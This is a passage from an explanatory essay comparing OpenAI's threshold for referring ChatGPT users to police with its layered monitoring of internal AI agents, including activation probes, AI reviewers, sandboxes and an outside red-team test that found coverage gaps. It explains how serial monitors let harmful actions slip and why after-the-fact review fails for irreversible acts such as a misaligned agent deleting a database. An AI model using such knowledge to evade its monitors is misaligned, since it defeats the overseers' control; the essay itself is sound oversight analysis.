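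Many people would accept 950 inquiries to prevent one school shooting if each meant a phone call or a short visit, but they might not if armed officers came to the door or the police kept a file on each person for years. The right threshold therefore depends on how the police respond, which OpenAI doesn't control and varies by country. That is a good reason for the direct contacts that Canadian ministers asked for.

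The last column looks like the best option, but its figures depend on investigators being able to tell real threats from harmless cases. If they can, the deeper investigations would nearly double the real threats referred while only doubling the mistaken referrals. However, investigators would mostly be reading the same conversations as the first reviewers, and some people who go on to commit violence write nothing that distinguishes them from people who don't. At four hours a case, the investigations would keep about five people busy full time, which a company of OpenAI's size can easily afford, but staff would also read far more of the private conversations of about 2,000 harmless users.

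A company can set lower thresholds for milder responses, since a mistake does less damage. OpenAI's April post describes two that involve people close to the user. Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's may receive a notice if reviewers see signs of acute distress, and adults would soon be able to name a trusted contact. Both seem designed mainly for users at risk of harming themselves. In October, the company added measures within the chat. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, reports that ChatGPT will withhold practical details about weapons from teenagers even if they show no violent intent, and that OpenAI can end chats that show a fixation on violence. Withholding an answer avoids the delay because it takes effect before any harm and needs no reviewer, but it also denies answers to some teenagers who have a harmless reason to ask.

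The figure of over 200 referrals between July and September 2026 is little help in judging whether the threshold is now right because, as Rijo points out, OpenAI gave no baseline. A more useful report would also include how many accounts the software flagged, how many a person read, how long each decision took, and what the police found. OpenAI expects to publish its first report in early 2027.

Even the police often can't tell whether a referral was correct. If a person they visit never attacks anyone, the person may have been harmless all along, or the visit may have changed their mind. But missed attackers make the news, much as missed cancers eventually turn up in a registry. A company will therefore hear a lot about the threats it failed to refer and very little about the people it reported by mistake. Over time, it is likely to lower its threshold for referrals further than the evidence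 justifies, unless someone also follows up the mistaken ones.

### Watching agents inside the company

OpenAI's own AI agents, when working inside the company, may have access to code and systems that outsiders can't reach. A misaligned agent, meaning one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, could misuse that access.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) divides the monitoring into four automated layers followed by a human response:

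- Layer 0 consists of activation probes, which are small detectors that look for warning signs in the numbers a model computes as it works.
- Layer 1 is a reviewer that is itself an AI model.
- Layer 2 is an investigative agent.
- Layer 3 is an automated investigation.

People respond to the output of these layers. A first check that uses few resources can cover a lot of activity, leaving the rest to slower checks that use more.

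But adding layers can also cause harmful actions to be missed. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each layer examines only what the previous one flagged, and passes on 90% of harmful actions and 5% of harmless ones. If the layers' errors are independent, only about six in every million harmless actions will reach a person, but only 66% of harmful ones will. If the layers tend to miss the same actions, the combined catch rate will be closer to 90%, though more false alarms will get through.

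When review layers run in series, each additional layer can remove harmful actions from what a person sees but can't add any. An extra layer may still be worth having, because a reviewer with fewer false alarms has more time to examine each harmful action. The Stockholm mammography study used the opposite design, in which an extra reader could only add to the cancers under consideration.

This kind of monitoring normally happens after the agent has acted, when another model reads the record of what it did. OpenAI says the aim is to let responders intervene before an incident escalates. That is realistic if the harm takes many steps. If an agent took an action every 15 seconds and someone stopped it after 20 minutes, it would have completed 80 actions, only a fifth of a harmful project that needed 400. But if its first action was to delete the only copy of a database, stopping it then would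 be too late.

Alongside monitoring, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists sandboxing and blocking safeguards, which work earlier. A sandbox is a closed environment that limits what an agent's actions can reach, whether or not anyone recognises them as harmful. Claude Code's classifier is an example of a blocking safeguard. In November 2026, OpenAI also introduced Control Room, which its *Safety* page presents as a way to track and stop AI workloads.

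OpenAI tests its monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits its current internal traffic, and has people try to defeat the system. Like planted errors, simulated attacks cover only what someone thought to include.

*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes an outside test by two researchers, one from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from the safety organisation Redwood Research. They found gaps in the system's coverage as it stood on 21 July 2026, when OpenAI was already expanding the system. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026), OpenAI has since told METR that it fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but METR has not checked the fixes.

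Researchers in AI control study how to use AI systems safely even if those systems try to cause harm. They conclude that people cannot rely on delayed review for irreversible actions, which need a check that can stop them before they happen.

### The same arrangement with different weak points

In both of OpenAI's processes, a person sees only what an automated check flags, and only after the event. The processes otherwise differ a good deal, mainly because OpenAI controls its own agents but not its users.

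| | ChatGPT accounts | Agents inside OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What the software examines | What users write and how they behave | What agents do, and signals from inside the model |
| What reaches a person | Flagged accounts and conversations, with their context | Cases that the automated layers raise |
| What the company can do | Refuse to answer, ban the user, notify a contact or the police | Stop the agent, limit its access, repair its work |
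| Where the harm happens | Mostly outside the company, perhaps months later | Possibly in the company's own systems, within seconds |
| Main cost of a false alarm | A user's privacy, and perhaps a police visit | Staff time and interrupted work |

Delay matters much more with agents than it did in the Tumbler Ridge case. The reviewers of that account had months to act, and reading it an hour after the flag instead of a week after would probably have changed nothing. They needed a better rule and a response that could reach the person behind the account. With an agent, the company can simply switch it off, but a correct decision can easily come too late. Spending more on faster review would therefore help with agents but do little for cases like Tumbler Ridge, where the money would be better spent on deeper investigations and on finding out what came of referrals.

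False alarms about agents also do much less harm. If a monitor wrongly stops an agent, an engineer loses some time and can restart it. OpenAI can therefore set its internal monitors to flag far more activity, up to the limit of what its staff can review.

Staff can also check a random sample of the agents' unflagged activity. Doing the same with ChatGPT users would mean reading the private conversations of people nobody suspects of anything. It would also find almost no would-be attackers, because they are so rare among hundreds of millions of users. For threats of violence, OpenAI is more likely to learn what its software misses from the police, the courts and journalists, usually after someone has been hurt.
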